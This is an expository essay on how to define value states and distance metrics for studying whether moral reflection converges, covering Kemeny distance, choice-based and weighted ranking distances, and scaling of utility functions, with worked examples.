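# Defining a state space and distance metric over value systems

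## Why value change needs a state and a distance

Moral reflection is thinking about one's values and sometimes changing them. Moral philosophers have long asked whether it converges, meaning that people who reflected long enough and well enough would end up valuing the same things. Economists, logicians and computer scientists have built formal models that bear on this question. Any such model needs a *value state*, which describes what a person values at one moment, and a measure of how far apart two value states are.

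Suppose Anna and Ben disagree about three public policies: a carbon tax, a school-building programme and a new motorway. Each scores the policies by how much they matter, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. At the start, Anna gives the tax 100, the schools 95 and the motorway 0, while Ben gives them 95, 100 and 0. After ten years of reflection, Anna's scores are 100, 90 and 0, and Ben's are 100, 10 and 0.

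Anna and Ben used to disagree about which policy was best, and now they rank all three in the same order, so anyone who compares rankings will say they have converged. But the largest gap between their scores has grown from 5 points to 80, so anyone who compares scores will say they have moved apart. This gap can also lead them to make different choices. Suppose each is offered either the schools for certain or a coin toss between the tax and the motorway. If they go by the average score, the toss is worth 50 to both, so Anna takes the schools and Ben takes the toss. Even when we know all the facts about Anna and Ben, "converge" has no meaning until we define a value state and a distance.

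The same ambiguity appears in real data. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models repeatedly rewrite their own standing instructions in 54 separate runs. A core of stated values (honesty, clarity, curiosity) persisted, while the words used to express them kept changing. Tracking the words would therefore have shown much more change than tracking the values.

### States, trajectories and distances

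A *state space* is the set of all value states that a model allows. If a value state is a strict ranking of three policies, the state space has six points, one for each possible order. With ten policies, it has 3,628,800. If a value state is a list of three scores between 0 and 100, the state space is a solid cube, and Anna's value state is a point in it.

A *trajectory* is the sequence of value states that one person or system passes through during reflection. In the space of rankings, Ben's trajectory has two points, (schools, tax, motorway) followed by (tax, schools, motorway).

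A *metric* is a rule that assigns a number d(x, y), never negative, to every pair of states x and y, and that meets three conditions:

- d(x, y) = 0 only when x and y are the same state;
- d(x, y) = d(y, x), so that the distance is the same in both directions;
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality, so that a detour through a third state never shortens the way.

The largest gap between two lists of scores is a metric, and it puts Anna and Ben 80 apart at the end.

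A *pseudometric* (sometimes called a "semimetric") keeps the last two conditions but allows different states to be at distance zero. One example, for lists of scores without ties, is the number of pairs of policies that two lists put in opposite orders. Anna and Ben are at distance zero by this count, although their scores differ. Ties must be excluded because they would break the triangle inequality. Someone who scored the tax and the schools equally would be at distance zero both from a person who prefers the tax and from one who prefers the schools, but those two are at distance one from each other.

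An *equivalence class* is a set of descriptions that a modeller treats as the same value state. The scores 100, 90, 0 and 10, 9, 0 could express the same view on two scales, as Celsius and Fahrenheit express the same temperature, and a modeller who thinks so will put them in one class. Any pseudometric defines such classes by grouping states that are at distance zero from each other, and it becomes a metric once each group is merged into a single state. In the example just given, the merged states are the six rankings. Choosing a pseudometric therefore means deciding which differences between people do not count as differences in their values.

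### What a value state must contain

Predicting where a ball will be a second from now requires its position and velocity, as well as the forces on it. Similarly, a person's value state should include enough information to determine how it will change when she hears a given argument. If x is her value state now and a is the next argument she hears, some rule F should give her next state as F(x, a). If chance plays a part in reflection, x and a should at least determine the probabilities of her possible next states. If two people in the same state hear the same argument and end up in different states, with no chance involved, the description of their state has left something out.

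Rankings fail this test. Suppose Carla and Dan both rank a bean stew above a beef stew, although both prefer the taste of beef. Carla does so because cattle suffer, and Dan because cattle farming warms the climate and so harms people who are not yet born. Both then accept an argument that people who do not yet exist have no claims on those who do. Dan switches to beef and Carla doesn't. Because they started with the same ranking and heard the same argument, no rule that takes only a ranking and an argument can predict both responses correctly. Economists usually treat the ranking as the basic fact about a person, but *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) derives it from the properties of the options that the person attends to, which allows two people to hold the same ranking for different reasons.

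Logicians ran into the same difficulty with beliefs. The standard theory of belief revision, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed in 1985, represents a person by the set of sentences she believes, and computes her new beliefs from that set and the sentence she learns. Friedman and Halpern object to this in *Belief Revision* with an example. Two agents both believe p and q, but one is surer of p and the other is surer of q. When they learn that p and q are not both true, each keeps the belief she was surer of and gives up the other, so they end up with different beliefs. If p is "one should always keep promises" and q is "one should always protect one's friends", this is an ordinary moral conflict. Friedman and Halpern propose revising a richer state that includes how strongly the agent holds each belief.

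A second case from Friedman and Halpern is a bigger problem for judging when reflection has finished. An agent believes both p and q, and is surer of q. Someone then tells her that p is true. Her set of beliefs doesn't change, but she may now be surer of p than of q, in which case she will drop q instead of p if she later learns that the two are incompatible. A trajectory that tracks only her set of beliefs can therefore appear to have stopped while she is still changing.

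How an agent's values change can also depend on her history. *Preferred History Semantics for Iterated Updates* (Berger, Lehmann and Schlechta, 1999) describes an agent who learns one fact, then another, and then that they are not both true. She will probably keep believing the more recent one. Had she learned them in the opposite order, she would have kept the other, even though her beliefs just before the last piece of news would have been the same. The example concerns a changing world, where newer information is more likely to be up to date, and perhaps moral reflection should not depend on order in this way. If it does, the value state has to include some information about the past.

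Thin states still seem perfectly workable as long as values don't change, because two people who will always give the same verdicts can share a point in the state space. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) discusses moral theories that permit exactly the same acts in every situation but give different reasons for doing so. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival traditions (consequentialism, Kantian ethics and contractualism) are like this. Jamie Dreier thinks that not much is at stake in the choice between such theories, but Dietrich and List reply that anyone who attaches significance to moral reasons ought to disagree. Dreier's view is much harder to defend once values can change, as Carla and Dan's did when an argument ended their agreement about dinner. Even someone who cares only about verdicts then has to consider reasons, because today's reasons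 help to settle tomorrow's verdicts.

### The cost of a complete state

A state could include everything that affects how a person's values change. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2018) comes close to this with its concept of a perspective, which includes everything that determines how a person would react to arguments, such as her mood and the arguments she already has in mind. She may move to another perspective when she encounters a new argument or forgets an old one. A perspective therefore meets the requirement by definition, but nobody can write one down, and Cailloux and Meinard stress that their method does not depend on anyone being able to.

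What they do is ask questions. An analyst presents two arguments and asks the person whether one defeats the other, and each answer gives one fact about the perspective she happens to be in. From there they define the part of her attitudes that would survive any change of perspective. An argument is decisive if no other argument would defeat it from any perspective she could take, and her deliberated judgment is the set of propositions that decisive arguments support. They then prove that, under certain conditions, an analyst can identify this set from answers the person could actually give. One condition is that chains of counter-arguments do not go on for ever. Another is that she wavers over whether one argument defeats another only if something defeats the first. So the thing an analyst ends up with is a list of propositions, which is easy enough to compare between people, and the perspectives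 themselves drop out. (The list need not be tidy. It can include a proposition and its opposite, if the person finds equally good support for both.)

Two perspectives would be hard to compare even with a full record of each. We can define a metric on any set by making the distance 0 between identical states and 1 between different ones. But two people never share every belief, memory and mood, so this metric puts everyone at distance 1 from everyone else, even people who agree about every moral question. A more useful metric has to weight the differences, and choosing the weights requires a judgment about what matters, such as how much a disagreement about torture counts relative to one about train times.

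One compromise is to let the full state determine how values change but measure distance on a summary of it. Suppose Carla's full state is her ranking together with her reasons, and the distance between her and Dan is the number of pairs they rank in opposite order. This distance is a pseudometric on the full states, so two people can be at distance zero while their reasons differ, and they may not stay at distance zero. Carla and Dan were at distance zero before the argument about future people and at distance one after it. Agreement on a summary is evidence of lasting agreement only to the extent that the summary includes whatever will cause the next change.

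### Spread, muddle and distance

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2004) is an early, informal attempt to discuss these matters in the context of artificial intelligence. It proposes that a very powerful AI should act on humankind's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". Yudkowsky describes extrapolated wishes by three quantities, which he calls "ad hoc" and expects to replace.

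*Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes become, whether because of real randomness, missing information or computational difficulty. An example is a person with a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.

*Muddle* is self-contradiction. A person who would not want the banana if she got it, and would complain if she didn't, is muddled.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person's present self, and how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. It is measured from the person's actual decision, called "ground zero". At a short distance, she would readily agree with the wish once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, she would need extended education and argument before the wish seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, her present self would find the wish incomprehensible.

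This is not a metric, and the definition does not require it to be symmetric. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and a later Fred who, after years of education, could help design an AI. The later Fred may easily understand his former self because he remembers being him, while the present Fred might need those same years to understand the later one. The triangle inequality cannot be checked either, because the grades are ordered but cannot be added. The closest mathematical concept is what Berger and colleagues call a pseudo-distance, which only orders pairs of points from nearer to farther and, despite its name, is much weaker than a pseudometric. Logicians use such orderings, for example, to pick out the nearest situation in which a new piece of information is true.

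Yudkowsky similarly uses distance to decide how much a remote wish should count. If our incomprehensible future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, that is a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying it. He treats agreement between different people separately, as coherence, which increases as more people's extrapolated wishes agree and as they hold those wishes more strongly. He uses "converges", which can have several senses, to refer to spread, meaning whether humanity's future course is predictable.

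Yudkowsky also allows that different starting definitions of volition might settle into different stable endpoints, or "all converge to essentially the same endpoint", and he is not very concerned about which. But judging whether endpoints are "essentially the same" requires a measure of the distance between them. In his later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI acts to whatever extent most people, after extrapolation, would predictably want the same things. That extent also depends on how finely one describes what they want.

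### The candidates

Researchers have proposed value states of about seven kinds, none of them complete in the way that a perspective is.

- A preference ranking puts options in order from best to worst and leaves out how much better one is than the next.
- A utility function gives each option a number, which brings back strength of preference along with the problem of choosing a scale.
- Computer scientists often work with a reward function, which gives numbers to the single steps of a course of action, and two very different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour.
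- In a model of weighted principles, such as the one in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person's state is the list of weights she gives to several values, and the weights produce her ranking.
- Someone unsure which moral theory is right can be in a state of divided credence, with a degree of belief between 0 and 1 in each theory.
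- Models of reflective equilibrium, the condition in which a person's judgments and principles fit each other, take the judgments and principles together as the state.
- A pattern of response records what a person or system would do or approve of in each situation, whatever the reasons.

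## Preference rankings and the Kemeny distance

A ranking of outcomes contains the least information of these value states, and its distance has the longest history. A modeller records a ranking by noting, for every ordered pair of outcomes (x, y), whether the person thinks x is at least as good as y. The answers must be transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Several kinds of ranking meet this requirement.

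- A *strict order* (or linear order) puts one outcome above the other in every pair.
- A *weak order* also compares every pair, but it can contain ties.
- A *partial order* has no ties, but it can have gaps, which are pairs that the person does not compare.
- A *preorder* can have both ties and gaps.

Ties and gaps in a preference ranking are easy to confuse, but a value state ought to distinguish them because a small improvement to one option can affect them differently. Someone who thinks that saving an ancient forest and saving a dying language would be exactly equally good (a tie) should prefer the forest once it has ten more trees. Someone who finds the two impossible to compare (a gap) will probably still be unable to compare them after the same change.

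### Counting pairs

The Kemeny distance between two rankings R and R′ is

d(R, R′) = Σ |I(x, y) − I′(x, y)|,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of outcomes, I(x, y) is 1 if x is at least as good as y in R and 0 otherwise, and I′ is the same thing for R′. It takes its name from the mathematician John Kemeny, who derived it from a set of conditions in 1959. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, trace its use back to 1750 and list several other names for it, including Kendall's tau and the inversion metric.

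Suppose R ranks the carbon tax above the schools and R′ ranks the schools above the tax. The ordered pairs (tax, schools) and (schools, tax) each add 1 to the sum, for a total of 2. If R′ has the two tied instead, only (schools, tax) differs and the sum is 1. Kemeny's unit is the smallest possible difference between two weak orders, which is one tie made or broken, so a full reversal counts as 2. Many authors who work only with strict orders, which have no ties, count a reversal as 1. This gives the swap distance, which equals the smallest number of swaps of neighbours needed to turn one strict ranking into the other. For strict orders, the two conventions carry the same information, but a distance of 6 means three reversals under Kemeny's convention and six under the other.

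Suppose Anna and Ben now rank four policies, with a hospital added to the tax, the schools and the motorway, and a third person, Ella, joins them. From best to worst, their rankings are:

- Anna: tax, schools, hospital, motorway
- Ben: schools, tax, motorway, hospital
- Ella: motorway, tax, schools, hospital

Four policies make six pairs, and the table shows which policy each person prefers in each pair.

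| Pair | Anna | Ben | Ella |
|---|---|---|---|
| tax or schools | tax | schools | tax |
| tax or hospital | tax | tax | tax |
| tax or motorway | tax | tax | motorway |
| schools or hospital | schools | schools | schools |
| schools or motorway | schools | schools | motorway |
| hospital or motorway | hospital | motorway | motorway |

Anna and Ben differ in two rows, Anna and Ella in three, and Ben and Ella in three. The swap distances are therefore 2, 3 and 3, and the Kemeny distances are 4, 6 and 6.

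With n outcomes there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the swap distance between two strict rankings is at most 6 for four outcomes and 45 for ten. Only a ranking and its exact reverse are that far apart. Dividing the distance by its maximum gives the share of pairs on which two people disagree, which can be compared across lists of different lengths. Two strict rankings drawn at random disagree on half the pairs on average. People with unrelated values therefore tend to be about 0.5 apart on this scale, while two people whose distance is near 1 rank the outcomes in nearly opposite orders.

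### Kemeny's conditions

Kemeny justified counting pairs by listing five conditions that a distance between rankings should meet and proving that only this distance meets them all. Each condition implies something about values.

*Metric.* The distance must be a metric in the sense already defined, so Anna is as far from Ben as Ben is from Anna.

*Betweenness.* A strict ranking lies between two others if, on every pair, it agrees with at least one of them. The betweenness condition requires that if R″ is between R and R′, then d(R, R′) = d(R, R″) + d(R″, R′). For example, the ranking (tax, schools, motorway, hospital) is between Anna's and Ella's, which are three swaps apart. It is one swap from Anna's and two from Ella's. Ben's ranking is not between them, because he puts the schools above the tax and both of them do the opposite. Going from Anna's ranking to Ella's by way of Ben's takes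 five swaps. Betweenness is useful for studying reflection because it distinguishes lasting changes of mind from temporary ones. If a person never reverses the same pair twice, the length of her trajectory equals the distance between its two ends. Any extra length comes from changes of mind that she later took back.

*Neutrality* requires that relabelling the outcomes in both rankings not change the distance. This is a strong demand for values because it makes the moral content of the outcomes irrelevant. Two people who disagree about whether torturing a prisoner is worse than insulting him are as far apart as two who disagree about whether tea is worse than coffee, as long as the disagreements fall at the same places in the rankings.

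Under *reducibility*, if two people agree on which outcomes come at the top and bottom, and in what order, deleting those outcomes must not change the distance between their rankings. A disagreement in the middle therefore adds the same amount to the distance however much agreement surrounds it.

*Normalisation.* The smallest positive distance is 1. This only fixes the unit.

Can and Storcken prove that reducibility follows from the other conditions, and the heart of their proof is short. By neutrality, the cost of swapping two neighbours can depend only on their positions. Take three neighbouring outcomes in the order xyz, and let c₁ be the cost of swapping the upper two and c₂ the cost of swapping the lower two. There are two ways to reverse the order in three swaps:

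- xyz, yxz, yzx, zyx, which costs c₁ + c₂ + c₁;
- xyz, xzy, zxy, zyx, which costs c₂ + c₁ + c₂.

Every ranking on both routes lies between xyz and zyx, so by betweenness both sums equal the distance from xyz to zyx, and therefore c₁ = c₂. The same reasoning applies to any three neighbours in a longer list, so every swap adds the same distance wherever it happens, and the distance between strict rankings is the number of swaps times a constant. Can and Storcken extend this to rankings with ties by showing that a tied ranking lies halfway between two strict rankings that break its ties in opposite ways. Farnoud and Milenkovic (2014) also prove the result for strict rankings in *An Axiomatic Approach to Constructing Distances for Rank Comparison and Aggregation*, where they call it "rather surprising" and conjecture that it holds with ties too.

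Dropping reducibility changes nothing, which is surprising because it looks like the condition that keeps disagreements at the top of a ranking from mattering more. We have to relax betweenness to make position matter, and give up neutrality to make content matter. Can and Storcken show that neither of these conditions is redundant by describing distances that violate only one condition. A distance that gives double weight to every pair involving one chosen outcome violates only neutrality, and might suit someone who thinks that one issue matters far more than the rest. The distance that is 1 between any two different rankings violates only betweenness.

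Neutrality causes a further problem, unrelated to moral importance. Suppose the government splits the motorway into ten possible routes, and Anna, Ben and Ella each replace the motorway in their rankings with the ten routes, in the same order. Nobody has changed their mind. Before the split, Anna and Ben were equally far from Ella. Now Anna and Ella disagree on 30 pairs, while Ben and Ella disagree on 21, because each route counts separately against the tax, the schools and the hospital. Giving each route a tenth of a policy's weight would fix this, but it would break neutrality and require somebody to decide which outcomes are versions of the same thing.

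The list of options also has to be finite. For infinite sets, economists have used other tools, such as the Hausdorff metric, which starts from a distance between the options. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, point out that when the list is finite and all options are equally far apart, the Hausdorff metric can only tell whether two rankings are the same or different.

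### Ties and gaps

Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell defined the distance for strict and weak orders. In 1973 Kenneth Bogart extended it to partial orders, using modified conditions. The formula stays the same. A pair that one person ranks and the other leaves uncompared adds 1 to the distance, half as much as a reversal. Economists call the result the Kemeny-Snell-Bogart metric.

Cook, Kress and Seiford (1986), in *An axiomatic approach to distance on partial orderings*, observe that Bogart's version does not allow ties. They give a single set of conditions that covers both ties and gaps, and prove that exactly one distance satisfies it. For each person, an ordered pair (x, y) gets 1 if the person prefers x to y, ½ if the two are tied and 0 otherwise. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two people's numbers. It agrees with Kemeny and Snell's distance on weak orders and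 with Bogart's on partial orders.

What remains open is how far a tie is from a gap. The obvious way to extend the Kemeny-Snell-Bogart metric, which Nishimura and Ok adopt, is to apply the original formula to all preorders. The philosopher Erich Rast, in *Perspectival Disagreement* (2018), applies a version of Bogart's measure in which a tie and a gap both get the number 0, and remarks that this may not always be desirable. The three methods agree about everything else:

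| How two people treat a pair | Nishimura and Ok | Cook and colleagues | Rast |
|---|---|---|---|
| opposite strict preferences | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| strict preference and tie | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| strict preference and gap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tie and gap | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When someone stops thinking that the forest and the language are equally good and decides that they cannot be compared, she moves the maximum distance on that pair, half that distance, or not at all, depending on the metric. Cook and colleagues get the middle value from an explicit axiom that incomparability is as far from a tie as it is from a strict preference. The assumption is tidy, but I see no moral reason for it.

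Ben Amor and Martel (2014), in *A new distance measure including the weak preference relation*, add a fourth relation, "weak preference", to strict preference, indifference and incomparability. Analysts use it when a person hesitates between preferring one option and being indifferent.

### Counting choices instead of pairs

The Kemeny distance ignores where in a ranking a disagreement falls. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*, argue that this makes it a poor guide to how differently two people would behave. In their example, four voters in the 2020 US presidential election all rank Trump and Biden above the two minor candidates. Two disagree only about the order of Trump and Biden, so they vote for different candidates. The other two both rank Trump first and disagree only about the order of the minor candidates, so they vote the same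 way. The Kemeny distance is the same for both pairs.

An alternative to the Kemeny distance, the *top-difference distance*, compares two people's choices from menus, where a menu is any set of at least two options. A person could choose any option that nothing else in the menu beats. The distance counts the options in each menu that only one of the two people could choose, and adds up these counts over all menus.

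Suppose five options, ranked x₁ to x₅, form 26 menus. If we swap the top two, the choice changes in every menu that contains both x₁ and x₂. The other three options can each be present or absent, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such menus. In each of them, one person chooses x₁ and the other chooses x₂, which adds 2 to the distance, for a total of 16. If we swap the bottom two instead, the choice changes only in the menu {x₄, x₅}, because every other menu that contains both also contains a better option. The distance is then 2. The Kemeny-Snell-Bogart metric gives 2 in both cases.

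Nishimura and Ok's second example compares two changes to the ranking x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄. One swaps x₂ and x₄, giving x₁, x₄, x₃, x₂. This reverses three pairs, each adding 2, so the Kemeny-Snell-Bogart distance is 6. The other replaces the ranking with that of a person who has no preferences and cannot compare any of the options. Each of the six pairs then adds 1, so the distance is again 6. By this measure, losing every preference is no bigger a change than swapping two options. The top-difference distance is 8 for the swap and 17 for the loss of all preferences. The swap changes the choice in four menus (the three pairs formed from x₂, x₃ and x₄, and the menu of all three), and each adds 2. The person without preferences could choose anything from any menu, so the six menus of two add 1 each, the four menus of three add 2 each, and the menu of four adds 3, for a total of 6 + 8 + 3 = 17.

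This seems right if a value state matters because of what it leads people to do. Someone who loses all her moral preferences has changed more than someone who has reconsidered her second choice. But the top-difference distance is zero between a person who thinks all options are equally good and a person who cannot compare any of them, since either could choose anything. It is therefore only a pseudometric on preorders, although it is a metric on weak orders and on partial orders.

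Two rankings can also be further apart than exact opposites. Opposite strict rankings of four options lead to different choices from all 11 menus, which puts them 22 apart. Nishimura and Ok calculate that the largest distance between two weak orders of four options is 26. The distance is 26 when, for example, one person ties A and B at the top, then ranks C above D, and another ties C and D at the top, then ranks A above B. These two people agree that A is at least as good as B, but their ties at the top increase the distance because several options could be chosen from the same menu.

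### How often each menu arises

Counting every menu once treats all menus as equally important. Baldiga and Green (2010), in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, instead give each menu a probability. For strict rankings, their distance is the probability that two people would choose differently from a menu drawn with those probabilities. If only menus of two can arise, and all are equally likely, this is the share of pairs on which the two people disagree, which is the Kemeny distance rescaled. If all menus of two or more are equally likely, it is the top-difference distance rescaled.

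For Anna, Ben and Ella, different assumptions about the menus give different pictures.

| Menus that can arise, all equally likely | Anna and Ben | Anna and Ella | Ben and Ella |
|---|---|---|---|
| any two policies | 2/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| any two or more policies | 5/11 | 7/11 | 8/11 |
| all four policies together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| any two policies except the motorway | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

In the third row, every option is always available, so only first choices matter, and these three people have three different ones. The distance is then a pseudometric, since people with the same first choice are at distance zero however they rank the other options. Baldiga and Green prove that, when the probabilities treat all options alike, any positive probability of facing a menu of two makes the distance a metric.

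The last row is more troubling for anyone studying convergence. Anna and Ella differ only in where they rank the motorway. If the government rules the motorway out, the distance between them falls to zero, although neither has reconsidered anything. A measure of this kind can therefore show convergence when only circumstances have changed. We could prevent that by fixing the probabilities permanently, but then we would need a reason to favour one year's menus over another's.

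People also rank things that nobody will ever have to choose between. For example, they have firm views on whether one historical atrocity was worse than another, and they change those views on reflection. A distance based on realistic menus gives such judgments no weight, while the Kemeny distance gives them as much as any other. That may be too much, but for a theory of values, as opposed to a theory of shopping or voting, it seems a smaller mistake than giving them none.

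### Weights for position and similarity

A more direct way to make the top of a ranking count for more is to weight each swap by its position. Farnoud and Milenkovic do this by relaxing betweenness, the requirement that distances add up through every ranking between two others. They require only that distances add up through at least one ranking between any two that disagree on more than one pair. They keep neutrality and allow different rankings to be at distance zero. The distances that meet these conditions are exactly the *weighted Kendall distances*. A weighted Kendall distance assigns a weight to swapping neighbours at each position, and the distance between two rankings is the smallest total weight of a series of such swaps that turns one into the other.

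Farnoud and Milenkovic illustrate this with a list of the ten best cities to live in, headed by Melbourne and Vienna, with Toronto fourth and Calgary fifth. Suppose swapping the top two cities has a weight of 1, and the weight is multiplied by 0.9 for each position further down. Swapping Melbourne and Vienna then gives a distance of 1, and swapping Toronto and Calgary gives 0.9³, or about 0.73. (They print 0.66, which is 0.9⁴.) The ordinary swap distance is 1 in both cases.

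Burak Can's *Weighted distances between preferences* (2014) instead starts from two conditions that define a class of position-weighted functions. He finds that only one function in the class is a metric that generalises Kemeny's, and it also works by minimising over paths.

Once the weights are unequal, the length of a trajectory depends on its route. Suppose that, in the reversal of xyz, the upper swap has weight 1 and the lower swap has weight 0.9. One route then has length 2.9 and the other 2.8, so the distance is 2.8. Two people could both reverse xyz without taking back a change, yet one could have a longer trajectory than the other. The excess length of a trajectory therefore no longer measures only the changes that the person took back.

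The choice of weights also matters a good deal. Nishimura and Ok prove that the top-difference distance between strict rankings is a weighted Kendall distance in which a swap at position k out of n has weight 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. With ten options, a swap at the top weighs 256 times as much as a swap at the bottom, compared with about 2.3 times as much under Farnoud and Milenkovic's 0.9 rule. Both rules give more weight to the top, but two people could easily have grown closer under one and not under the other. Farnoud and Milenkovic also consider weights that count only swaps across a boundary, such as the one between the first and second pages of search results. Applied to values, a rule like that would register a change only when a concern entered or left a person's top ten.

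Their other proposal is about content. Toronto and Calgary are both in Canada, while Melbourne and Vienna are on different continents, so exchanging Melbourne and Vienna may change a reader's impression of whole countries. To capture this, Farnoud and Milenkovic allow any two items to trade places, neighbours or not, at a cost that is lower when the items are alike. A person who comes to prefer one malaria charity to another would then have moved less than a person who comes to prefer an opera house to a malaria charity, which is surely what most of us would say. (If all trades cost the same, the second-and-last trade in Nishimura and Ok's example costs 1, although it reverses three pairs.)

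These weights require information that the rankings don't contain. A list of n outcomes needs n − 1 position weights and a similarity weight for every pair of outcomes, which is 45 pairs for a list of ten. Farnoud and Milenkovic suggest taking position weights for search results from data on how often people click on each result, and weights for voting from experiments on how people perceive different ranks. It is hard to think of a comparable source for moral rankings. People who reflect on their values disagree, for example, about whether eating meat resembles killing a person, so anyone assigning similarity weights would have to take a side.

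### When the bottom matters most

Most of this work comes from economics and computer science, where the options are candidates, products or web pages. Rast's earlier paper, *Modeling Value Disagreement* (2016), applies the same tools to values. It uses a ranking to represent a single value, such as a person's view of what is better in some respect, and defines twelve yes-or-no notions of disagreement within a group. Rast finds these too coarse for many purposes, so he extends two distances, Kendall's tau and Spearman's footrule, to rankings with ties. The footrule adds up how many places each option moves. He also shows that counting only opposite strict preferences as disagreement does not give a proper distance, because the triangle inequality can fail when there are ties, as it did for lists of scores.

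Rast then makes these measures sensitive to position and, unlike the economists, gives up symmetry. In the version in *Perspectival Disagreement*, he multiplies the number of places each option moves by a weight that depends on its place in one person's own ranking. With four options, the weight is 4 for her first choice, 3 for her second, and so on. Suppose John ranks four options a, b, c, d, and Mary ranks them c, a, b, d. From John's side, a and b each move one place and c moves two, so the total is 4 + 3 + 4 = 11. From Mary's side, the total is 8 + 3 + 2 = 13, because John puts her favourite two places lower. Rast thinks disagreement often feels asymmetric in this way to the people involved. Outside observers who weight positions by their own rankings can also differ. One may find Mary more than twice as far from John as from Bob, while another finds the two distances nearly equal. Rast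 offers these measures for cases where an option's importance depends on its position, and does not suggest that they should replace ordinary distances.

He also gives a case where the importance of a disagreement does not match its position in the ranking. A country is secretly building nuclear weapons, and three politicians rank four responses. John ranks sanctions first, then diplomatic pressure, a threat of military intervention, and air strikes without warning. Bob swaps the first two, and Mary swaps the last two. Any distance that gives more weight to the top of the ranking puts Bob further from John than Mary is. But sanctions and diplomacy are unlikely to kill anyone in the short run, while air strikes probably will, so it is at least as natural to think that the more serious disagreement is between John and Mary.

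This seems to me a strong objection to top-heavy distances in ethics, because much of morality concerns the bottom of the ranking. People who agree about which acts are best may still disagree about which are worst, and disagreement about the worst can matter more in an emergency, when the good options are gone. Rast's solution is to let each person assign importance to positions separately, so that the lowest positions can count most. But the politicians in his two versions of the story have the same rankings. In the other version, they are setting priorities after a terrorist attack, choosing among measures such as more cameras and better police training, and Rast thinks a disagreement about the top matters more there. The two cases differ in how much worse one option is than the next, which a ranking leaves out.

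## Utility functions and the choice of scale

Because a utility function gives each outcome a number, it can record that John thinks air strikes far worse than a threat of intervention, but sanctions only slightly better than diplomatic pressure. The numbers need a meaning, because otherwise any scores that fit a person's ranking would do. Economists usually find one in choices between gambles. Anna, who scores the tax at 100, the schools at 90 and the motorway at 0, finds the schools exactly as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of the tax and a 10% chance of the motorway. Ben gives the schools only 10, so for him a 10% chance of the tax is enough. (Some of this difference may be caution about risk, which gambles alone can't separate from strength of concern.)

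John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that such numbers exist whenever a person's preferences between gambles meet four conditions. She can compare any two gambles, and her preferences are transitive. If she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is as good to her as B. And mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third doesn't change which she prefers. A person who meets these conditions chooses as if she were maximising the average of some utility function u.

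The conditions do not fully determine the numbers. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) explains that if u describes a person's preferences, then so does ku + c for any positive number k and any number c. These changes preserve the ratio between any two differences in utility, so on every version of Anna's scale, the schools lie 90% of the way from the motorway to the tax. Her value state is therefore the equivalence class containing u and all its rescaled and shifted versions.

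The raw difference between two utility functions is therefore meaningless. The Euclidean distance between two lists of scores is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps. Anna's list (100, 90, 0) is 80 away from Ben's (100, 10, 0) by this measure, but 121 away from (10, 9, 0), which is her own list on another scale. Taking the smallest distance between any version of Anna's function and any version of Ben's does not help, because dividing any two functions by a large enough number brings the distance between them close to zero.

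### Range, variance and angle

The usual solution is normalisation, which picks one function from each class before comparing them. *Range scaling* subtracts the lowest score and divides by the gap between the highest and lowest, so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. *Variance scaling* subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance (the average squared gap from the mean).

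Correlation avoids choosing a scale. It is the cosine of the angle between two lists of scores after subtracting each list's mean, and neither a shift nor a positive rescaling affects it. A correlation r of 1 means identical preferences over gambles, and −1 means opposite ones. Correlation is equivalent to variance scaling, because the Euclidean distance between two variance-scaled lists of n scores is √(2n(1 − r)). Both methods therefore always give the same answer about which of two people is nearer to a third. The Pearson distance, which computer scientists use for reward functions, is another rescaling of the same quantity.

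Range scaling can give a different answer. Take three people who score the tax, the schools, the hospital and the motorway, in that order, as follows:

- u = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- v = (1, 0.6, 0.6, 0)
- w = (1, 0.8, 0, 0)

These lists already run from 0 to 1. To correlate u and v, we subtract their means, which gives (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) and (0.45, 0.05, 0.05, −0.55). The products of matching entries sum to 0.45 and the squares sum to 0.75 and 0.51, so r = 0.45/√(0.75 × 0.51) = 0.73. The same steps give 0.70 for u and w.

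| Measure | u and v | u and w | Nearer to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| range scaling, Euclidean distance | 0.85 | 0.80 | w |
| range scaling, largest gap | 0.60 | 0.80 | v |
| variance scaling, Euclidean distance | 1.48 | 1.56 | v |
| correlation (higher is nearer) | 0.73 | 0.70 | v |

Range scaling gives all three lists the same lowest and highest values, so they can differ only on the schools and the hospital. Correlation measures how well one list fits another after the best shift and stretch, and v fits u slightly better than w does because it treats the schools and the hospital alike, as u does. Someone whose values moved from v to w would move closer to u by the first measure and farther from it by the other three. The first two rows also differ, although both use range scaling, so the choice of scale alone does not determine the distance.

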